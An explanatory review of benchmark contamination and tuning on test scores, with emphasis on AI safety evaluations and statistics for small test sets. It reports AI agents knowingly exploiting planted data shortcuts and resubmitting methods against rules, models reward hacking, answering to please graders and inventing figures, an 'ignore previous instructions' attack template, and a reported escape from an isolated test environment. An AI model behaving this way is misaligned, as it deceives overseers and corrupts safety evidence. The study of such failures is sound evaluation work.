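Submitting the same method repeatedly is the simplest form of selection bias, and the permitted search differed from it only in degree. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, so many of the scores probably came from models that were almost equally good. The highest score would then be partly due to luck even if no agent had broken a rule. The 2.4% also covers only detected cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

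### Agents that take planted shortcuts

Prasad and colleagues found far more misconduct when the shortcut was in the data. Agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs on the artificial prediction tasks described earlier. Each of the seven agents had 180 runs, covering three tasks, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions, with ten repeats of each combination. In half the runs, agents were told only to get the best score. In the other half, they were also told not to use strategies such as exploiting duplicates or entities that appear in both training and test data.

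| Agent | Exploited a shortcut, no rule | Exploited a shortcut, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule helped a lot only with GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 looks much more honest than the others, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%.

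Agents exploited the shortcut in 82.5% of runs when training and test rows shared entities and in 72.5% when the test rows had near-copies in the training data. The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because a model that doesn't use the shortcut does better with more data. But the rate did not fall in the task with shared entities, where looking up an entity's known values remained the easiest way to get a high score.

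In the runs that both judges classified as exploiting a shortcut, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. Making agents assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce shortcut use. They exploited a shortcut in 56.3% of runs with the assessment and 55.6% without it.

The rates of 57.1% and 2.4% are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues hid the test items, banned specific shortcuts and checked the code before it ran. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut and let the agents read the test labels, although the instructions forbade using them except through the official scorer. The difference suggests that keeping cheating rare depends heavily on what agents can access and who checks their work, since instructions alone did little to prevent it.

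### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues also tried to fix ten failures at once in larger models. Running 30 to 50 benchmarks for every attempt would have been too slow, so they had the agents optimise the Petri audit directly. Only sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty came from the original list, and the other seven failures included misinformation, self-harm and child safety. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two open models. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B.

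In the main experiment, Petri was the test that nobody had tuned on. Here it guided the search, so these improvements may include gains specific to Petri's auditor and judge. To guard against some ways of cheating the audit, Chen and colleagues rejected models that produced nonsense, showed more signs of recognising a test, became worse on one of the ten problems or refused harmless requests more often.

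The agents pushed refusals right up to the allowed limit. For GLM-4-32B, the best accepted model scored 21.61 on the combined measure of progress and the best rejected one scored 48.02. Every model between them failed the refusal check. The check compared the lower end of a model's confidence interval with a limit of 1.024, which the winner's matched exactly. For Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001. When so many models are close to the limit, the winner is selected partly because the audit happened to underestimate its refusals.

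In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model. The seven-point gap probably understates the difference, because the same audit was used both to choose the best of the 50-plus solutions and to score it. The fairness of the comparison also depends on whether Anthropic used similar audits to guide the released model's training.

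### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June, describes the company's safety tests of the model. Anthropic says it aims to minimise any overlap between training and its alignment assessment that could make the results less reliable. Unless otherwise noted, none of the alignment evaluations use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training, and many cover behaviour that the training does not directly target.

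This is a useful commitment, and it covers more than exact copies of test items. But in the statement, Anthropic doesn't explain how it compared the tests with the training, how different two scenarios must be to count as separate designs, or whether the results influenced the training. Anthropic tested the model continuously throughout the later stages of training, and developers normally do this so they can act on what they find. If Anthropic changed the training in response, the final scores come from tests that helped shape the model, even though the prompts were separate.

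The card also describes a "training-data review". Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise tens of thousands of transcripts of Sonnet 5's behaviour during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Anthropic was looking for reward hacking and unexpected actions, and it reports no comparison between the training tasks and the alignment tests.

The review found no clear evidence of unexpected goals, but made-up information had clearly increased. In one case, a user wanted only a dollar figure for three water heaters, and the model invented $8,400 without access to the price lists. In other cases, the model gave an answer that contradicted its own reasoning because it predicted that the grader expected that answer. A model that learns to satisfy graders in this way can also score well on any later test with similar graders.

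The same card has an unusual example of overlap in its tests of prompt injection. The coding test used an automated attacker that had been trained on 40 scenarios against a set of earlier models, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5. Tuning an attack on the test scenarios makes it stronger, so it should make a model look less safe than it is. But this attacker was trained against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the previous model in the series, and not against Sonnet 5. When both models could reason before answering, it succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5.

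Anthropic warns in a footnote to these results that Sonnet 4.6's rate should be higher for this reason and is not directly comparable, but it still calls the difference a substantial improvement in the main text. Two other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. In a competition where experts attacked the models in new scenarios, the attack success rate on coding tasks fell from 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.1% for Sonnet 5. In 129 browser environments that Anthropic says it never used in training, the rate fell from 50.7% to 0.93%. Anthropic's description of the 40 coding scenarios includes no such assurance.

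Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports reward hacking on two kinds of coding task. The first kind is problems from Anthropic's training distribution on which earlier models often cheated, for instance by writing code that works only for the visible test cases. The second is impossible tasks from outside that distribution, where a model can only give up or cheat.

| Model | Cheated on tasks like those in training | Cheated on impossible tasks | Cheated on impossible tasks when told not to |
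|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |

The first column alone makes it look as if Anthropic had almost eliminated the problem. The gap between 0% and 50% doesn't measure the effect of overlap, because impossible tasks encourage cheating much more than difficult ones do. The ranking of the models is more informative. Haiku 4.5 cheated most often on the familiar tasks but least often on the impossible ones without the warning, so the familiar tasks were a poor guide to which model would cheat most elsewhere.

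### The case for and against training on evaluation signals

A developer who never let evaluation results affect training would keep her scores valid but leave known faults in the model. If she learns that her model gives in to mistaken users 60% of the time, she should try to fix this, and she can only tell whether a fix works by measuring again.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why alignment researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure the ability they care about. But alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm once people rely on it, and they can't safely release a powerful model to find out.

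Chen and colleagues add that automating this work is comparatively safe for well-understood failures, because fixes are judged against benchmarks chosen in advance. When people judge the results by impression, they can miss an agent's mistakes. The team's hidden benchmarks and audits support the claim that optimising several proxies can improve behaviour beyond those proxies, at least in small models and over short conversations. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

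Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the same process could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Optimisation removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. People still have to judge what a good score on a proxy implies about a model in use, and they are often wrong. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but here the correction might come only after the release of a dangerous model.

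They expect the problem to grow when agents begin to design the measures as well as optimise them, since any flaw in a measure would affect all the research based on it. Their case relies more on argument than on experiments, and it concerns systems more capable than today's. They concede that many of current models' errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Chen and colleagues' results also give some support to this concern. Their single-benchmark searches produced high scores but almost no general improvement, and only tests outside the search showed this. Those tests were available because other jailbreak benchmarks already existed, but a newly discovered failure may have only one test, or none.

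Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating several pieces of evidence as independent when they share a weakness. Suppose, for example, that a developer initially thinks her model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A safe model would pass all ten of her tests, and a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that would let any dangerous model pass, the probability falls only to about 9%. Tests that steered the same training can easily share such a flaw, because the developer kept changing the model until it passed them all.

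## How can overlap be detected and its effect measured?

The choice of detection method depends mainly on what the evaluator can access. A developer with both the training data and the test items can search one for the other, while an outside tester has only the model, and often only its answers. Every method misses some kinds of overlap. Finding overlap also doesn't show how much it changed the score, which requires a separate measurement.

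### Searching the training data

The simplest method is to search the tuning data for exact copies of test items. This misses a copy if even one comma has changed, so analysts usually normalise both texts first, for example by removing punctuation and converting capitals to lower case. By searching for copies, Górski and colleagues discovered that Baszta's training data contained nearly all of PL-Guard.

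Comparing whole texts fails when a test item sits inside a longer web page, so developers look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI flagged any test item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, and compared shorter items whole. OpenAI preferred to flag too much rather than too little. The rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests, even though in every case OpenAI inspected, the training data contained only the passage and not the question or its answer.

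Rewording defeats this kind of search. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rewrite test items so that n-gram matching no longer detected them. In one mathematics problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained small models on the rewritten items and gave them the original tests:

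| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. These gains are probably close to the worst case, because Yang and colleagues trained only on rewritten test items and repeated the MMLU items 16 times. An accidental copy in a large training set would have much less influence.

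Yang and colleagues also tested detection methods on pairs of texts, half of them rewritten items and half unrelated. A 10-gram search had an F1 score of zero on the rewritten items. This result is less informative than those for other methods, because the researchers had rewritten the items to escape such a search.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. The analyst flags any pair of tuning and test texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. One embedding model had an F1 of at least 0.805 on reworded English questions in three MMLU subjects, but at most 0.179 when the questions were translated into Chinese. A multilingual model handled the translations well but had an F1 of only 0.111 on reworded questions about US history.

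No single similarity threshold suits every subject. Questions about abstract algebra resemble each other so closely that a threshold of 0.4 flags many unrelated pairs. Raising it to 0.8 avoids these false matches but misses reworded questions in sociology.

Yang and colleagues use embeddings only to shortlist the training texts most similar to each test item, and then ask a strong language model whether any of them is the same question. The method had an F1 score of at least 0.94 in all their tests. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, it found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, although nobody had tried to hide the overlap. In the training set of the mathematics benchmark MATH, it found slightly reworded versions of 79 of the benchmark's own 5,000 test questions.

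Some of these matches may be coincidences. One CodeAlpaca match is a request for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a standard exercise that two people could easily write independently. It is also unclear how much a problem must change before it counts as a new problem rather than a rewording. Yang and colleagues found training and test problems in GSM8K that differ only in their names and numbers, and left open whether this counts as contamination.

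### A clean result for a guardrail

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, report a search for overlap that found none. Their guardrail, Tri-Guard, reads an AI agent's plan before each action and tells the agent to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Tri-Guard lowered the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42%.

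To check for leakage, Sun and colleagues compared the training data of the guardrail Tri-Guard with six groups of tasks and tool descriptions from ASB and AgentHarm, the two benchmarks they used. Many short word sequences appeared in both the training data and the benchmarks, as expected in any English text, but no sequence of 10 or 13 words did. They take this as a sign that Tri-Guard generalises and has not memorised the tests.

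The result supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody copied long passages of those texts into the training data. Sun and colleagues built the data from other safety benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 merge and rewrite many of the tasks. If those benchmarks shared items with ASB or AgentHarm, the rewriting could have hidden the overlap from an n-gram search.

The six groups also leave out the templates that deliver ASB's attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Tri-Guard's training data included attack templates from another benchmark, so it may have learned to recognise similar phrases. The search also covered only the fine-tuning data, not the earlier training data of Tri-Guard's base model, Qwen3.5-9B. There is no evidence that Tri-Guard benefited from any of this, but an n-gram search could not have ruled it out.

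### When the training data are closed

Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can then search for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a marked file. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count canary strings among the accepted controls against leaked test items. But the code protects only copies that still contain it, and someone who pastes a question into a forum post will usually leave it out, as will a model that rewrites the question.

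A tester can also give a model the first half of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. This requires only ordinary access to the model. Yang and colleagues point out that a correct completion doesn't prove contamination, since some endings are easy to guess, and that a model trained on a reworded item won't reproduce the original.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test with a known false-alarm rate, based on the order of the items in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model that has memorised the file will.

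In the basic version, the tester obtains the model's probability for the whole file in its published order, shuffles the items many times, and obtains the probability of each shuffled version. He then calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model has never seen the file, the published order is equivalent to one more random shuffle, so the p-value is uniform except that it moves in small steps. Posterior predictive p-values often lack this calibration. But 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01, and each shuffle requires another pass through the file.

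Oren and colleagues therefore divide the file into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring items and shuffle within each group. For every group they compute

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

and use a t-test to see whether the average of s is above zero. A small but consistent preference for the published order can then produce a very small p-value.

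To validate the test, researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten benchmarks, each between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 31 tests, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they advise caution about this result.

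The method fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models and reported contamination of multilingual benchmarks in every model except the base version of Gemma. One of those benchmarks, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. If these questions are adjacent in the file, even a model that has never seen them may assign a higher probability to the published order. Gemma's negative result suggests that this effect doesn't explain all the positive results.

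The method cannot be run if the provider does not release the model's probabilities, and it does not detect test data that has been reworded or reshuffled. A high p-value therefore only makes it unlikely that the model saw many copies of the file in its published order.

### Rescoring without the flagged items

The direct way to measure the effect of overlap is to train the model twice, with and without the test items, as Sharma did with small models. This is too expensive for large models. OpenAI meant to remove all benchmark items from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and the company could not afford to retrain the model. Instead, it removed the flagged items from each test and scored the model on the rest.

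This comparison mixes two effects. Let c be the share of items the search flagged, F the model's score on them, and C its score on the clean items. Let F₀ be what the model would have scored on the flagged items if it had never seen them. Then

full score − clean score = c × (F − C) = c × (F − F₀) + c × (F₀ − C)

Rescoring gives only the sum of two terms. The first, c × (F − F₀), is the inflation the developer wants to measure. The second, c × (F₀ − C), is the part of the difference that arises because the flagged items were easier or harder to begin with.

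On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, OpenAI's search flagged 29% of the items. GPT-3 scored three points lower without them, so it must have scored about ten points higher on the flagged items than on the others. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI suspected that the flagged items were easier, since the people who wrote them had copied from web pages. It couldn't prove this, so it put an asterisk next to the result.

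On most benchmarks, GPT-3's score hardly changed when contaminated items were removed. Other developers have reported similar results. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), among the tests with enough clean items to compare, only PIQA and one other had a clean score more than 1% below the overall score. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a model scored slightly higher on two heavily flagged benchmarks after the most contaminated items were removed.

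Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) show in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* why it can be wrong to conclude that an overlap was harmless. They examined public collections of brain scans used to train and test tumour classifiers. In the most popular collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical image in the training set. None of these matches was an exact copy, so a search for identical files would have missed them all.

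Near-matching needs to be checked for false positives. In a collection of chest X-rays that contained no duplicates, a standard method for comparing images flagged 93% of the test images because all chest X-rays look broadly alike. Vangala and colleagues switched to a stricter pixel comparison, which flagged none.

One study trained nine kinds of neural network on the official training images and scored each with and without the 460 duplicates. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 0.009 higher on average without the duplicates. The best network scored 0.950 both times.

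By the formula above, the networks did about three points worse on the duplicated images than on the others. They could have memorised nothing, or memorisation could have added two points to their score on the duplicated images if those images were naturally five points harder. Vangala and colleagues tried to measure this difference in difficulty with two image models, one medical and one general-purpose, that had not trained on any of the collections. The duplicated images were 3.5 points easier for the medical model but 10.1 points harder for the general-purpose one, so the comparison did not show whether the networks had memorised anything.

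The remaining images were also contaminated. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the test images to their original source, which recorded patient numbers. For 192 of these, or 95.5%, the training set contained another scan of the same patient.

A still larger problem affected every image. The scans without tumours came from a different source than the scans with tumours, and the files differed in size, dimensions and compression. A classifier using only these file properties distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network reached 0.989, and ResNet-50, a widely used one, reached 0.967. The networks did not receive the file properties, but each source probably leaves traces in the pixels as well. A network could therefore score highly by learning to recognise the source, and removing duplicates from the test set would not prevent this.

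Rescoring can also change which model appears best, even when few items overlap. Vangala and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 3.3% of test images in the CIFAR-100 image benchmark duplicated training images, and that removing the duplicates changed the ranking of models.

### Rebuilding the benchmark

A more demanding check is to build a new test the same way as the old one and run the same models on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) for an image benchmark that researchers had used for years to choose models. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

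The newest models lost the least on the new test. If years of tuning on the old test had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest time to fit that test. The models also kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely explanation. Contrary to this conclusion, Vangala and colleagues cite the same drops as evidence of overfitting to the test.

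*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces much of the ImageNet drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones. To make the two sets equally difficult, they asked people whether each image showed the object in its label, and matched the sets on the share who said yes. With only a few people per image, that share is a noisy measurement.

A hypothetical example shows how noise makes the new set harder. Suppose clear images get agreement from 80% of people and unclear ones from 50%, and ten people judge each image. The old set was filtered and has three clear images for every unclear one, while the new candidates have three unclear images for every clear one. Among images on which exactly seven of the ten judges agreed, the true agreement averages about 75% in the old set and 61% among the new candidates. The new images are therefore less clear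 on average, despite having the same measured agreement. This is a form of the winner's curse, since some of the new images were selected because chance raised their measured agreement. Correcting for this bias reduced the unexplained part of the drop from about 11.7 points to 3.6.

The Kaggle competitions discussed earlier provided similar evidence, as rankings on the public holdout closely matched those on the final test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this deeply surprising, given that thousands of teams can compete on the same data.

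Results for language models were more mixed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight points lower on it than on GSM8K, while the strongest models dropped little. Uneven drops can change the ranking of models with similar scores. They are also harder to explain by a difference in difficulty alone, especially since models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to drop more.

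More recent comparisons often match the old and new items less carefully. In Young's comparison of public and new safety prompts, for example, the new prompts were of a different kind. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores differed widely, and concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But these are the competitions with the largest average gaps, so they are not typical. The averages also include early entries, made before anyone had done much tuning, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two test sets.

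Small changes to existing items avoid part of this problem. Angulo and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which language models that did well on word problems often failed when the names or numbers changed, or when the problem included an irrelevant detail. A new name shouldn't make a problem harder, so a drop in accuracy after a name change suggests that the model depended on familiar wording, but an irrelevant detail may make the problem harder for anyone.

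A tester with only an old and a new test set can use a control model that can't have seen either one. Suppose a suspect model falls from 80% on the old set to 70% on the new one, while a model trained before the old benchmark existed falls from 80% to 74%. The new set's greater difficulty then probably accounts for six of the ten points, and contamination for the other four. The two models need similar scores on the old set, because the ImageNet results show that weaker models can lose more on harder items. The brain-scan study shows that even reasonable controls can give different results.

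### Records of tuning

None of the searches can detect tuning on test scores. A developer who tries 50 safety prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the test adds no test items to her training data, so there is no memorised file to find. The score may drop on a rebuilt test, but the drop could have other causes, and only a record of what she did can show whether tuning was responsible.

The most useful record is a log of every time anyone scored a version on the test set, with the date, version and result. The developer would also need to note what she changed afterwards and whether anyone had read the test items. Chen and colleagues kept records of every attempt, which let them catch agents resubmitting unchanged methods.

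Even a simple count of the scores reported on a test set helps estimate how much luck could inflate the best one. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting, although no competitor had seen the tasks. If all 10,000 entries had a true score of 50% and independent errors, the formula for the best of many scores implies that luck could add up to 21 points to the winning score. Real entries differ in quality and make many of the same mistakes, so the actual figure is probably far lower. However, the formula does not account for competitors seeing their scores before trying again.

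A log of test runs is easiest to trust when someone other than the developer runs the test, because a developer with her own copy of the items can score any number of versions without telling anyone.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by which precautions fail to stop it. They argue mainly that keeping a test set private prevents only one type, direct contamination.

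| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded or translated | A public benchmark in web training data | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The source of the item | Private medical questions based on published case reports | Trace sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks for | A "prediction" of a gene discovery made before training ended | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
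| Distributional | The pattern behind the item | New word problems on a familiar template | Alter names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key online | Isolate the system and review its transcripts |

The claim is convincing for the four other types, because the model can get the relevant information without access to the private items. Acquired contamination involves no overlap between tuning and test data, and it can differ from one run to the next, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. Isolation may fail too, and Angulo and colleagues point to the July 2026 incident in which models being tested at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment.

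However, tuning on scores does not obviously fit any of the taxonomy's five types. The ARC Prize tasks were private, but the reported scores still revealed information about them. Keeping test tasks private is therefore not a complete defence, even when none of the five types has occurred.

Angulo and colleagues also examined how well evaluators report their precautions. Two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards from AI companies, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. For the first capability score in each document, they recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight items, including precautions against each type of contamination.

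The two coders often disagreed on the 29 documents that both included after a trial round. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across the eight items, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder coded five documents twice and matched their own earlier codes with a kappa of 0.84, so carelessness is probably not the main reason the two coders disagreed.

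Some of the low kappa values are misleading. For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because nearly every code was "omitted" and they would have agreed that often by chance. For acquired contamination, kappa was low because the coders often disagreed about whether a system had any way to reach the answers during the test.

After an author settled the disputes, 38 documents remained. Only 5% fully reported a precaution against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. Among the 21 documents where the system could access outside information, one fully reported a precaution against acquired contamination. The finding that full reports on derivative, temporal and distributional contamination are rare is fairly reliable, because both coders seldom found any. The figure for acquired contamination is much less certain. The coding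 rule also somewhat understates how open companies are, because it doesn't count precautions that a system card describes only for a later benchmark.

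## How can a safety test stay valid when data are scarce?

A developer with thousands of test prompts can tune on some of them and keep the rest for the final check. Safety tests are often much smaller, because people have to write the harmful prompts and check the answers. When there are only a few hundred prompts, each one used for tuning leaves fewer for the final check, which weakens the evidence for any claim about the model's safety.

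### The rule of three

Suppose a model refuses all of n harmful prompts. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a model with that rate gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 prompts and no failures, the bound is 1%. If the developer spends half of the prompts on tuning, it is 2%. Failures raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

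Losing half the prompts increases uncertainty by the largest factor when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, going from 300 prompts to 150 widens the margin of error from 3.4 percentage points to 4.8, a factor of 1.4. If the test finds no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate doubles.

The rule also assumes that prompts fail independently, but prompts from one author or one type of attack tend to fail together. If n prompts come in groups of m, and failures within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

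n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. For 300 prompts in six groups of 50, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces the effective number to 87.

### Dividing the prompts

The easiest protection is to tune less. Djuhera and colleagues found that the best threshold for SafeMERGE usually lay between 0.6 and 0.8 across models and tasks. Someone applying the method to a new model could therefore fix the threshold at 0.7 in advance and use every prompt for testing, as long as the prompts don't come from the benchmarks used to find that range.

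If she has to tune, the usual design is a three-way split. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a version of it in guidelines for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. The evaluator improves her methods on a development suite and reports the score on a separate test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends three sets with no items in common:

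- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over

This protects the final score from anything the evaluator learns while tuning, but the proportions leave too few prompts for measuring rare failures. With 300 prompts, the evaluation set would have 60 to 90, and a perfect result would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 4.9% to 3.3%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of prompts in the tuning set usually matters more. It wrote them mainly for tests of ability, where models get many items wrong and small sets can be informative. A safety developer will usually want to reverse the proportions and put most of the prompts in the evaluation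 set.

The direction of the error also depends on what the test measures. If an evaluator tunes on the evaluation set of a dangerous-capability test, the model looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, whereas doing the same in a test of refusals makes the model look safer than it is.

A random split puts prompts from every source into both sets, so it can't reveal that a setting works only on familiar wording, as DonkeyRail's threshold seems to have done. To test for this, the developer assigns each source, or each family of attack, entirely to one set. This protects external validity but leaves very few independent units. If a model has no failures on three test sources drawn at random from all sources, then by the exact form of the rule, up to 63% of all sources could still contain prompts that defeat it. With six test sources, the figure is 39%.

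### Correcting for the choice instead

A developer who listed her settings in advance doesn't have to split the prompts at all. She can run every setting on all of them, choose the best and widen the bound to allow for the choice. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of settings k. A bound for each setting then has an error probability of 0.05/k, so the chance that any of the k bounds is wrong is at most 5%, whichever setting she picks and however strongly their errors are correlated. With no failures, the bound becomes

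p ≈ (3 + log k) / n

For 20 settings, log k is also 3.0, so the bound on 300 prompts is 2%, the same as she would get by using half of the prompts for tuning. The correction gives a tighter bound than the split with five settings (1.5%) and a looser one with 100 (2.5%).

The correction also lets her use all 300 prompts to find the best setting. But she has to finalize the list of settings before testing, so she can't read the failures and then add a 21st. The corrected bound also applies only to the sources she has, because she used all of them to choose the setting.

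### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every prompt for both purposes while keeping each prompt away from the choice it judges. For 20 settings and six sources, it works as follows:

1. The developer runs all 20 settings on all 300 prompts and stores the 6,000 results without looking at them.
2. A program sets aside source A and picks the setting with the fewest failures on the other five sources.
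3. It records how many of source A's 50 prompts defeat that setting.
4. It repeats this for sources B to F and adds up the failures over all 300 prompts.
5. It picks the final setting using all six sources.

The method needs no extra runs if the settings only change instructions or thresholds, because steps 2 to 5 just rearrange stored results. If each setting requires training a model on the same data, she has to retrain the model in every round.

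The resulting rate describes the procedure of choosing the best of these 20 settings and applying it to a new source. It does not measure the final setting, and the six rounds may well choose different settings. The six results also depend on each other because any two rounds share four of their five tuning sources, so the usual confidence interval is unreliable.

If one setting wins all six rounds of nested cross-validation, the total is that setting's failure count on all 300 prompts, the same optimistic number the developer would have reported without any precautions. The method is still right on average when the settings are equally good, because on other data sets the rounds pick different settings and the total then tends to be too high. But a developer with only one data set can't treat zero failures as a 1% bound on the failure rate. If she fixed the list of settings in advance, she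 can use the Bonferroni bound of 2%.

The choice of setting must also be automatic, because a person who has read the responses from source A can't forget them when choosing for the round that leaves source A out.

### Thinning repeated runs

Models often answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so some evaluators run each prompt many times and count the failures. Data thinning splits such a count into two independent parts, one for tuning and one for testing. Suppose the model fails x times in m runs of a prompt. The analyst simulates drawing r of the m runs at random, without replacement, and counts the failures among them. She uses that count for tuning and the remaining failures, out of the other m − r runs, for testing. If the runs are independent and all have the same failure probability, the two counts are independent too.

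For an agent that succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, ten randomly drawn runs contain one success about 53% of the time, no successes about 24% of the time, and both successes about 24% of the time. Thinning is useful when an analyst has only the totals. If she still has the individual results, she can split the runs instead, which is equivalent.

This method can't be used when each prompt ran only once, because a single failure has to go to one part or the other, which makes the two parts dependent. It also protects only against chance variation between runs. Both parts contain the same prompts, so a setting that happens to suit those prompts will do well in both.

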